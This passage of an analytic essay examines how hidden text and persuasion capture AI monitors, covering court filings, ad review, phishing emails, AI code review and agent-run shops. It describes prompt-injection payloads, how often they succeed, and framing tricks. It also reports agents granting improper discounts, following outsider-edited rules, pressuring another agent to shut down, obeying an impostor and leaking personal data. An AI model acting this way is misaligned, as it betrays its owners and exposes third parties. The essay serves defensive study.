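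The judge found the text and ordered the plaintiff to explain why the court shouldn't sanction him. His reply contained more white text, this time a joke. On the morning of the hearing he filed two more documents, one with a hidden greeting and the other with a hidden link to a video. The judge didn't click on the link but asked what it was, and the plaintiff said it led to a *Nosferatu* video.

He told the judge that the original text was an audit of the court's AI systems. Some earlier orders had contained only the word "DENIED", and he said he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his pleadings. That was a reasonable question, but his method had the same flaw as the supposed traps in the preprints. He asked for the ruling he wanted, when he could have tested for AI with a harmless instruction.

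In August, the court sanctioned a litigant without a lawyer for hiding an instruction to AI in his motion. The judge noted that courts give people without lawyers some latitude but still hold them to the same rules as everyone else. The instruction could have worked only if an AI read the motion, but a court has good reason to punish the attempt even if none did. If it waited for proof that hidden text had changed a ruling, it would have to work out what its software would have written without the text.

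### Hidden text as an ex parte communication

Courts restrict *ex parte* communications because a judge who hears privately from one side may believe something that the other side could have corrected. A hidden instruction in a plaintiff's filing has the same effect. Everyone receives the file, but only the software processes the instruction, so the defendant has no chance to object to it.

Hidden text is in one respect worse than a private phone call, which a judge can disclose, refuse to listen to or let the other side respond to, because a judge who reads an AI summary may not know there was a message. The summary looks like the work of the court's own neutral assistant, which makes it more persuasive than the same argument from a party.

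Hidden text is easier to deal with in another respect, because it stays in the court file, whereas the EPA's unrecorded phone calls with industry left nothing for outsiders to examine. Anyone with a copy of the filing can look for it by selecting all the text on the page or searching for suspicious words, and can do so years later with better tools. Lawyers who hide an instruction in a filing therefore risk their reputation for as long as the file exists.

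A plaintiff's court filing also goes to the defendant's lawyer, who wants to find fault with it and gains by showing the judge that the plaintiff tried to cheat. Peer review rarely has a reader with such a motive. Manuscripts are usually confidential, so rival researchers can't inspect them, and a reviewer who broke the rules by uploading one to a chatbot has a reason to stay quiet about anything odd. Arsel and Brown found their examples only because the papers were public. Journals could invite more scrutiny by publishing the submitted version of each paper they accept, along with the final one.

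Openness would help less if the defendant could see the filing but not the court's AI summary of it. The usual remedy for an improper private message is to put it on the record and let the other side answer. A court could do the same with AI by giving both sides the text its tool extracted and the summary it produced. The defendant could then object to a biased summary even without knowing what caused the bias. The court could also have the tool read images of the pages, so that the tool and the judge start from the same document.

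The defendant in the Connecticut case was contesting the claim, but many requests for a default concern someone who has never responded to the lawsuit. In those cases, nobody on the other side is likely to check the filing for white text, and a busy court has the most reason to leave the reading to software.

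## Advertisements and web pages that address AI reviewers

Advertising platforms check ads before showing them, and AI can now do some of that checking. The platform is the principal, the AI reviewer is its monitor, and the advertiser is the monitored party. The advertiser controls both the ad and the web page it links to, which the reviewer may also read.

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code also contained text hidden from shoppers and written for an AI system that reviews ads. The text was disguised as new instructions from the system's operator, and it included a claim that a compliance team had already cleared the ad and a request to approve it. The page contained 24 such attempts, hidden in different ways and partly in different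 languages, so that one might get through if a filter caught the others.

Unit 42's researchers saw the hidden text on the page but not a platform's decision, so their evidence doesn't establish what their March 2026 report calls the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review. They know of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an ad checker in actual use, and it isn't clear that an AI reviewer ever read this page. A platform could test the text's effect by running its reviewer on the page with and without the text. If only the version with the hidden text passed, that would be capture, because the error would favour the seller, break the platform's own rules and come from the seller's text.

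### Eight pages in a million

In April 2026, Google reported searching for hidden instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software first looked for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then sorted the matches by intent, and people checked the results. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand.

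The same week, the security company Forcepoint published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, in which Sewani describes ten live pages that the company found with similar phrases. One contains instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and Unit 42 had already listed that site in March. Sewani names ad review among the systems at risk, but none of the ten pages addresses an ad reviewer, and the report doesn't show that any of the instructions worked. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

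To measure how common prompt injections are on the web, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. They then reviewed the matches, partly in groups, to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. That left 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million, on 285 of the 24.8 million sites. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction at that time.

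The true rate is probably higher, because the search could miss unusual wording, other languages, text inside images and pages that show an instruction only to AI visitors. The search also provides little evidence about ads. Common Crawl finds pages mainly through links and site maps, so it may miss a scam seller's page that people reach only by clicking an ad. Khodayari and colleagues list five kinds of AI system that the instructions seemed to target, none of them ad reviewers.

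### Who writes these instructions, and why

Khodayari and colleagues sorted 15,387 instructions by aim. Some of the instructions came from two search services for internet servers. An instruction can have several aims, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Aim | Share | Typical request | Would success be capture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI | 58% | Return random numbers | Usually not |
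| Protect content or personal data | 27% | Do not train on this text | Usually not |
| Expose AI visitors | 20% | Include a certain phrase in the reply | No |
| Unclear | 17% | Drop the current task | Depends on the reader |
| Promote a product, page or person | 10% | Write only a positive review | Yes, if the AI is judging it |
| Steal information | Under 0.1% | Reveal secret keys | No |

Site operators wrote most of these instructions themselves, and many don't want AI systems to use their pages. A program that collects text to train a model isn't monitoring the site, so an owner who turns it away hasn't captured a monitor. A prank that makes an assistant talk about cows makes it less reliable but favours nobody. Some instructions are meant to help. Google found sites that asked AI assistants to add useful context to their summaries, and Unit 42 begins its report with a note asking AI agents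 not to follow the examples in it.

A shopper who asks an AI to compare products is using it to monitor sellers, and a seller who secretly instructs it to give praise is trying to capture it. The study found 1,521 promotional instructions of this kind on 139 sites. About two thirds promoted content or products, a third were demands for positive reviews, and 48 promoted job candidates.

The effect of a hidden instruction depends on who reads the page and for what purpose. Sewani describes a hidden notice that claims the copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer questions about a page, and asks for a poem about corn instead. On a personal website, this may be a protest or a joke. But if a factory put the notice in its compliance report, and an agent monitoring the factory for nearby residents obeyed it, the residents would get a poem instead of a warning. A count of hidden instructions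 therefore doesn't measure the number of attempts at capture.

### Why plain text is riskier

As with PDFs, software that extracts the text of a web page discards the signs that some of it is hidden. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections, which listed a subscription at £52, and hid six instructions in it. The text extractor dropped two of them and passed on the other four as ordinary page text. One of these was for the AI to tell him that the subscription was free.

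Khodayari and colleagues used 100 real instructions from the web to measure how much a page's format affects whether models follow the instructions in it. They gave the pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for summaries, for a total of 5,200 runs. They then checked by hand whether each model had followed the instruction.

| Format of the page | Model followed the instruction | Run failed |
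|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured outline of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text, and the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. The researchers think the richer formats help because they show the model that an instruction comes from a hidden element or a code comment rather than from the article it is supposed to summarise.

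The longer formats seem safer partly because some runs failed when the text didn't fit into the model's memory. If we count only the runs that finished, the rates for HTML and the full response rise to about 1.4% and 0.3%, still well below 3.9%. The outline is the fairest comparison with plain text because few of its runs failed.

The plain-text figure may also be too low. More than half of the instructions in the whole collection were in headers, technical notes that a server sends with a page, which plain text leaves out. If the sample of 100 included many of these instructions, the models never saw them in plain text, so they followed a larger share of the instructions they did see.

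Noticing an instruction doesn't always protect a model. In six runs, a model warned that the page contained a malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The experiment used whatever people had put on their sites, but much of that was crude, and a determined seller can do better. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes StakeBench, a benchmark that ran 3,168 trials against two AI web agents. Instructions planted in web content succeeded in 42% to 68% of cases. Sometimes a competing seller lost out but the shopper still got an acceptable recommendation, and so would have had no reason to complain. In another test, changing only a product's picture raised the agent's rate of choosing that product from 10% to 77%, and preserving the page's structure would not have helped against this.

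Independent information might help AI reviewers resist deceptive pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler tested 26 models on two real malicious sites. On one, a fake page of software documentation, four models paid the attackers for a worthless licence key. The other impersonated a cryptocurrency service and contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged it legitimate when they had no trusted reference, but no model did when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. GPT-5.4 had mostly resisted hidden instructions in Li and colleagues' test of AI peer review, so a model that does well at one monitoring task may still fail at another. An ad platform could give its reviewer similar help by supplying the seller's business registration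 or past complaints.

### A low success rate at scale

Suppose a platform has an AI review 10 million ads a month, and every ad with a hidden instruction is a scam that the AI would otherwise reject. The table shows how many scams would get through. The number of ads, the one-in-1,000 rate and the 1% success rate are invented. Khodayari and colleagues found the rate of eight in a million for web pages and the 8% success rate for small models reading plain text.

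| | 8 ads in a million contain an instruction | 1 ad in 1,000 contains an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ads with an instruction | 80 | 10,000 |
| Scams approved if 1% of instructions work | About 1 | 100 |
| Scams approved if 8% of instructions work | About 6 | 800 |

If one ad in 1,000 contains an instruction to the AI reviewer and only 1% of those instructions work, 100 scam ads are still approved every month. If 20,000 people see each one, the scams get two million views. These totals depend heavily on how many advertisers try this, which no public study has measured.

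Sellers can also try again after a rejection. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of approval, a seller needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one approval. At 8%, nine attempts are enough. A platform can make this harder by suspending accounts after a few rejections.

But attempts may not be independent. A 1% success rate could mean that any instruction works once in 100 tries, or that one wording in 100 works almost every time. The second is worse for the platform, because a seller who finds that wording can use it on every ad, and others can copy it. A platform that uses the same model for every review has the same weakness in all of them, whereas a corrupt human reviewer can approve only the ads assigned to them. People already copy these instructions. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions.

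Copying also makes the instructions easier to find. A platform can search for known templates and reject any ad page with hidden text addressed to an AI. On the open web, such searches produce many false alarms, and more than half of the study's initial matches in Common Crawl were innocent. An ad platform should get fewer, since a page that sells glasses has little reason to discuss prompt injection. It would still miss some cases, because a page can disguise its wording to get past simple searches, as the one Unit 42 found did.

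### Emails with two readers

An AI assistant that summarises an inbox is a monitor too, because it judges which messages are genuine and urgent. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the email security company Barracuda, that targeted both the assistant and its owner. The sample email looked like ordinary internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. It had a password-protected attachment, which security software has trouble inspecting, and opening the attachment would lead to stolen passwords or malware. The email also contained hidden text that could make the assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. Someone who would have ignored the email might then open it because they trusted their assistant.

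The attackers need the assistant to misjudge the email in their favour before they can steal anything. This makes the email an attempt at capture, unlike a hidden request for secret keys, which doesn't depend on a favourable judgment.

Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino describes what the hidden text could do but reports no case of an assistant obeying it. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported hidden prompts in harmless-looking emails. Forcepoint has shown in a laboratory that such prompts can work. In Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, hidden text steered every run of one email summariser, but that system had no safeguards. Barracuda recommends removing hidden text before an assistant reads a message and having a person approve payments.

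Some phishing emails mislead the monitor without giving it orders, so a filter that looks only for hidden commands would miss them. According to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026), Barracuda identified more than a million attacks that used large amounts of harmless text, hidden from the recipient but visible to email scanners. As in information capture, the attackers use volume to bury the few suspicious words among innocent ones.

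## How a description sways a judgment: AI code review

People who write software together usually check one another's changes before adding them to the shared code. On GitHub and similar sites, a contributor submits a *pull request*, which contains the changed lines and often a description of what the change does and why. A reviewer reads both and approves the change or objects. AI took part in reviewing one in seven pull requests by late 2025, according to an industry report cited in *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026).

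The project is the principal, the AI reviewer is its monitor, and the contributor is the monitored party. Contributors don't need the hidden commands that some researchers and litigants have used to influence the reviewer, because it is supposed to read their description of the code. But the description doesn't change whether the code has a security flaw, so if the reviewer's verdict on the same code changes with the wording, that is a framing effect.

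### The same file under five wordings

Alexopoulos and colleagues measured this effect with 250 real security flaws from open-source projects, using the affected file before and after each repair. Three of the flawed files were empty, which left 497. Six models judged every file under five wordings of the request, making 14,910 queries. One wording was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the file had a flaw, and two suggested or asserted that it had none. The assertions also named the type of flaw.

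GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the flawed files when the request was worded neutrally, but only 3.6% when the request asserted that the code was free of the flaw. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A milder assurance had much less effect, changing the rates of four of the six models by less than two percentage points, though Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 68.4% to 14.6%.

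These figures suggest that a few reassuring words can make a model miss flaws it would otherwise find, but the results for the repaired files suggest something different. The table shows the share of files each model flagged and the gap between the two shares in percentage points.

| Model | Neutral: flawed files | Neutral: repaired files | Gap | "No flaw": flawed files | "No flaw": repaired files | Gap |
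|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 0.4 | 3.6% | 2.0% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 2.7 | 79.4% | 66.4% | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 1.6 | 53.8% | 49.2% | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 0.0 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 1.7 | 75.5% | 54.9% | 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 7.7 | 88.8% | 71.2% | 17.6 |

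Under the neutral wording, most models flagged nearly everything. If GPT-4o-mini checked 100 flawed files and 100 repaired ones, it would flag about 194 of them under the neutral wording and about six after the assurance. It could hardly tell flawed files from repaired ones in either case, so the assurance mainly made it less likely to flag files at all.

The gap can mislead, because a model that flags almost everything has no room for a large one. Signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer can tell a signal from noise, has a measure that allows for this:

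*d*′ = *z*(share of flawed files flagged) − *z*(share of repaired files flagged),

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A *d*′ of zero means that the model can't tell the files apart. For GPT-4o-mini, *d*′ was about 0.1 under the neutral wording and 0.3 after the assurance, while its threshold for objecting rose by 3.8 on the same scale. For Opus, *d*′ went from 0.5 to 0.7 and the threshold rose by 0.6. In all six models, the threshold moved further than *d*′ did.

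The task was hard because half of the files had more than 700 lines and a typical repair changed only five. The researchers also checked 240 apparent false alarms on repaired files and found that a quarter pointed to real but unrelated bugs. For Opus the share was 57.5%, which would reduce its false-alarm rate from 88% to roughly 37%.

Models also often flagged a flawed file for the wrong reason. When Opus flagged a flawed file, it named the actual flaw 54% of the time under the neutral wording and 61.5% of the time after the assurance. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table shows that Opus correctly identified the flaw in about 52% of the flawed files before the assurance and 55% after. The same calculation for Sonnet gives 41% and 44%. For these two models, the assurance mostly removed objections to something other than the actual flaw. GPT-4o-mini named only eight of the 247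 flaws after the assurance.

A change of threshold can still do harm. If a project accepts whatever its reviewer doesn't flag, a less suspicious reviewer lets in more flaws. If a contributor's words make the reviewer less suspicious, the extra errors all favour that contributor, which would meet the working test for capture. This experiment doesn't show that, because the researchers put the assurance in their request rather than in a contributor's description.

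### Newer models and a "volume knob"

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found the same pattern in eight mostly newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They varied the wording of the task, what the model was told about the code's author, and the result of an earlier check. The wording of the task had the largest effect. In a set of C and C++ code that was half flawed and half harmless, each additional percentage point of detected flaws came with almost exactly one additional point of false alarms across 48 combinations of model and cue. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as the cues making a model more or less willing to object without making it better at finding flaws. About half of the models' objections were right, as they would be if the models had flagged files at random.

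A project's maintainers can also sway the review through the wording of their request. Models found 16 percentage points more flaws on average when asked to identify violations of secure coding guidelines than when given a neutral request, and about 3.5 points fewer when asked to verify that the code followed the guidelines. Maintainers who worry more about missed flaws than wasted time could reasonably ask for violations, as long as they expect more false alarms.

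A reviewer could have good reason to look harder at a newly hired programmer's code, since a newcomer may make more mistakes than an expert. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a closer look at harmless code should find nothing, yet false alarms rose along with detections. They also examined nine flawed files that GPT 5.2 had called safe but flagged after being told that an eminent security engineer had written them. It identified the actual flaw in only two. Most models reacted the other way and were less likely to flag code attributed to the expert.

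The false alarms alone don't prove that the models reasoned badly. A rational judge who can't tell much from the code has to rely on what is known about its source, and would object more often to code from a risky source, whether the code is good or bad. The wrong explanations are stronger evidence of bias. But even a rational judge is easy to steer if the monitored party supplies the information about the source.

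### Taking the description away

Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested two widely used AI reviewers, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on private copies of 20 real projects. Each pull request reintroduced one of 33 security flaws that the project had already fixed. When the description said only which files had changed, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33. Stock reassurances did not reliably help contributors and sometimes made the reviewers more suspicious. But determined contributors can still get flawed changes approved, and 32 of the 33 eventually passed in this experiment.

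The researchers then removed the description from those 32 pull requests and had the AI review them again, which restored detection in 16 cases. Also removing the contributor's commit messages (short notes stored with the change) and code comments restored detection in 12 more. These 28 were all the cases where the contributor's text was responsible. The other four had passed even with the bare description, three because of a separate bug in CodeRabbit's own system and one because the flaw mattered only in a set-up that the project advises against.

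Removing the description restored detection in 12 of 17 cases for Claude Code, but in only four of 15 for CodeRabbit. A project that relied on CodeRabbit and removed only the description would still have missed the other 11.

Telling a model to ignore misleading text helps some models but not all. Shahriar and colleagues tested this by placing misleading text around flawed code and measuring the share of previously caught flaws that each model then missed. A detailed warning reduced that share from 33% to 9% for GPT 5.2 and from 45% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but raised it from 16% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five open models still missed between 39% and 88% with the warning. Removing the text prevents it from influencing the model at all, which an instruction can't guarantee.

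This protection may matter less for the newest reviewers. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers that run on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 and can execute the code they check, in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*. When contributors could change only the wording around 159 known flaws, the reviewers approved 1.3% to 8.2% of the flawed changes, depending on the model and the kind of text.

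### What the reviewer loses

The removal experiment covered only flawed changes, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. It therefore can't show how many good changes a reviewer would reject without the contributor's explanation. This is a serious worry because some models flag nine out of ten repaired files.

Human reviewers value descriptions. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, surveyed 64 developers, who considered it important for a description to state the purpose of a change and explain the code, partly because this preserves the reasons for later readers. The study also analysed 80,000 pull requests and found that a statement of the kind of feedback the contributor wanted predicted acceptance better than any other element of the description. This correlation may exist because careful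 contributors write both better code and better requests, or because contributors benefit from telling reviewers where to look. However, the paper cites earlier research in which 34% of pull requests had no description, so reviewers often manage without one.

The benefit is harder to establish for AI reviewers. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge the quality of code changes with and without their descriptions. For four older commercial models, including GPT-4o, the description raised the average F1 score from 36.1 to 62.1. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of positive cases it finds.

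The description clearly changed the models' verdicts, but the scores are poor evidence that it helped them judge well, or that a project would lose much by removing it. Half of the changes in the test had been merged into the project and half had not, so a model that gave every change the positive label would have scored about 67. Accuracy rose from 28% without the description to 50% with it, which is what random guessing would achieve. The description also barely helped the models find the line with the problem, which they did on the first try in 16.6% of cases with it and 16.4% without it.

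One example from Hu and colleagues shows why the benefit and the danger of descriptions are hard to separate. A code change removed one of the comparisons a program used to decide whether two search results were equal. Without background, the model flagged the removal as a possible source of errors. With the description and the related bug report, it treated the comparison as unnecessary. Hu and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it may be one, but someone writing a misleading description would want to change the model's judgment in the same way.

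Background from someone other than the contributor may be a better choice. Many changes respond to an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that a user of the software may have written. In the same test, the issue helped the commercial models find the problem line more than the contributor's description did, raising their first-try success to 18.9%. Atlassian, a software company, gave its AI reviewer more information about the changed code and the existing comments on the pull request, and developers then resolved 42% of the AI's comments, up from 32%. However, the contributor may have written some of the existing comments, and the AI comments that developers resolved weren't necessarily correct.

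Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tested eight models on 350 pull requests. When given only the changed lines, the models found between 15% and 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. They did worse as more of the surrounding material was added to the prompt.

A project could keep both safety and context by reviewing each change twice, first without the contributor's text and then with it. If the AI flags a problem only in the first review, a person should check whether the description contains a fact that resolves the problem or only reassurance. This would make reviews slower, and a model that flags nearly everything would send people far too many cases, so the method would work best with a model that raises few false alarms.

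### Explaining a refusal

A reviewer normally explains its objections, but a detailed explanation can also help a contributor who wants a flawed change approved. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, approvals of flawed code rose from 11.9% when the reviewer gave only its verdict to 20.8% when it explained itself fully.

Honest contributors need the same explanations. Gong and colleagues cite a study of 100 correctly rejected changes in which AI coding agents fixed the problem 8% of the time when told only that the change was refused, and 21% of the time when also told why. If reviewers refused 10,000 changes, ten of them from people trying to slip in a flaw, and both results applied, explanations would lead to about 1,300 more honest repairs and about one more approved flaw. Explaining would then be worthwhile unless one approved flaw did more harm than about 1,500 repairs did good.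 A flaw that harmful is unlikely in a hobby project but quite possible in code that thousands of other programs depend on.

Regulators face the same choice when they decide whether to publish their inspection criteria. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) models an expert who must decide how much to reveal about how they evaluate others. Its main case is auditing, but it also discusses the stress tests the US Federal Reserve uses to check whether banks are financially healthy. If the Federal Reserve reveals too much about its methods, banks may adjust to the test instead of becoming safer, but if it reveals too little, they may not know what to improve.

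*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) objects that decision-makers often cite the risk of gaming without showing that it outweighs the benefits of disclosure. It argues that significant gaming is usually possible only when the criteria are weak proxies for what the decision-maker wants to know. When a criterion is causally linked to the decision-maker's goal, the easiest way to satisfy it is often to do what the decision-maker wanted.

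In code review, a convincing description is weak evidence that code is safe, because a contributor can improve the description without changing the code. Passing a test that tries to exploit the flaw is much stronger evidence. A project also loses less by publishing such a test, although code can pass it and still be unsafe in ways it doesn't cover. Likewise, a regulator can publish an emissions limit while keeping the dates of its surprise visits secret, as with the back-checks in Gujarat.

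A project could also give full explanations to contributors it knows and only brief ones to strangers. That would give an unknown attacker less help, but honest newcomers would lose the most, since they know the least about the code. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who had first earned the project's trust.

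## Persuasion over repeated dealings: shopkeeping agents and political delegates

A factory that deals with the same inspector every month has many chances to sway them, while someone who submits a single code change has only one description to sway the reviewer. In his account of cultural capture, James Kwak gives three reasons why officials drift towards an industry's views even without bribes. They more readily believe people they see as part of their own group (*identity*), people they look up to (*status*), and people they know and will meet again (*relationships*).

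Long contact doesn't win over every official on every matter. A 1992 study of Australian nursing-home inspectors by Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite found that capture was narrower and more situational than theorists had assumed. It may therefore be more useful to ask when monitors give in than to classify them as captured or honest.

An AI agent can deal with the same outsiders for weeks, and they might gain influence over it even though it has no friends or social standing. This could happen because the model tends to agree with whoever is talking to it, because it keeps a memory of earlier dealings, or because it can't check who is speaking. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies.

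### Discounts for anyone who asked

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. It had to protect the shop's money from customers who wanted cheap goods, so it faced much the same pressure as an inspector, though it wasn't strictly a monitor.

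The customers, who were Anthropic employees, persuaded the agent to offer numerous discount codes. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% employee discount when 99% of its customers were employees. The agent called this an excellent point and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

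The agent gave in as easily to the critic of its discounts as to the people who wanted them. But far more people wanted discounts than objected to them, so agreeing with everyone led it to favor the customers.

Some of the agent's mistakes were plain incompetence. It passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The discounts, however, meet the working test for capture because they all favoured the customers, worked against the shop's goal of making a profit, and followed from what customers said. The agent still refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions, so its weakness also depended on the situation. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant ordinary requests.

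### A manager with the same weakness

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company used newer Claude models and added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour Cash was a monitor because it set sales targets and decided whether to grant the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently.

After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. The manager denied more than 100 requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and a refund gives up more than a discount because it returns the whole price. Anyone who tracked only discounts would have thought the manager much stricter than it was.

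Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite the manager. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. When left alone overnight, they sometimes exchanged increasingly extravagant praise for hours. A second agent adds little protection if it is as agreeable as the first and relies mainly on the first agent's account of each case.

Fixed procedures helped more. Before quoting a price or delivery time, the shopkeeper had to check both with its research tools. Its inventory system always showed what the shop had paid for an item, and a new tool let it collect payment before ordering. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but both became more realistic, and weekly losses largely stopped. These measures don't require the agent to be less agreeable, since it still sees what an item cost when a customer pleads for a bargain.

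Anthropic changed the models, instructions and tools over the same period, so it can't say how much each change contributed. Customers had also begun to tire of haggling.

The agents remained gullible in other ways. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed, without a record of the votes or any other evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a particular choice. The shopkeeper believed this, and at the end of the confused election it announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive. The organisers had to step in. On another occasion, both agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. They were right to change course, because anyone could check that claim by looking up the law.

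### Forged minutes in the newsroom

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week trial in the newspaper's newsroom. The first version of the agent started with $1,000. Only a handful of people used it at first, and it refused to order a PlayStation 5 or cigarettes. The newspaper then opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists.

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced two hours in which everything would be free. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the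 newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

The second version had a newer model and the manager, and for a while it rejected price cuts. Long then posted a forged company document and the minutes of an invented board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the manager's authority and stopped all sales for profit. The shopkeeper warned the manager that this looked like fraud, and the manager demanded that one of four named people confirm the meeting. After further discussion with the shopkeeper, the manager accepted the minutes anyway, and everything was free again.

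The agents had recognised the forgery and asked for sensible evidence, but their refusal was only text in a conversation, and later text outweighed it. If software had locked prices until somebody confirmed the minutes through a separate channel, they would have stayed locked however long the agents talked. The journalists needed to succeed only once, like a seller who keeps resubmitting a rejected ad.

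Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up, which made it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the test, told The Wall Street Journal that this model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic offers its users.

A newer agent resisted a similar trick. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test by about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune*. One of them forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and presented a request as officially approved, but the agent rejected it. However, a single letter is much weaker pressure than three weeks of persuasion. When dozens of requests arrived at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. An agent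 that relies on its own notes can carry such errors into later decisions.

### Rules that an outsider could edit

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and files for storing their memories and instructions. Each agent had an owner. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

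A researcher who didn't own the agent Ash suggested that the two of them write a constitution for the chat server. Ash agreed and saved a link to it in its memory file. The document was on a website where the researcher could keep editing it, and the researcher later added "holidays" with their own rules of conduct and a list of banned members. When reminded to check the constitution, Ash followed the new rules. It sent another agent a manipulative email meant to make that agent shut down, and it removed several people from the server, including researchers. It also shared the link with a third agent, although nobody had asked it to.

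Cultural capture usually takes years of contact, but the researcher had to persuade Ash only once and could then change its rules at will. Ash's memory file held only a link to the rules, so an owner who compared today's file with yesterday's might have noticed nothing when the rules changed. Rotation, which gives a restaurant a new inspector, wouldn't have helped either if the replacement agent had read the same file.

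The same thing could happen to the residents' agent. Suppose it and the factory agree on a guide to reading the quarterly reports, and the factory hosts the guide on its website. A year later the factory adds a line that emissions during start-up don't count. The agent follows its saved link and stops raising alarms about start-up emissions. The residents could prevent this by storing their own copy of the guide and requiring their approval for any change.

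### Who is speaking

Ash also gave way to a researcher with a genuine grievance. It had published a post naming six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash offered to remove the name, but the researcher rejected this and each later offer as inadequate. Ash then deleted all the names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server, though it refused to delete its entire memory. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to respond to people's distress made these concessions possible. After more than an hour of pressure, the owner told Ash that it could stay, and Ash immediately agreed.

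Ash therefore gave great weight to the owner's instructions, which made the owner worth impersonating. After Ash had refused several requests, one researcher changed their display name to the owner's. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation. There Ash accepted the name, deleted its memory and settings files on request, and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

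In this case Ash remembered too little, and its suspicion did not carry over from the first channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without a reliable ID.

Many requests succeeded without impersonation. When a researcher said a request was urgent, one agent handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, then disclosed it when asked for the email's full text.

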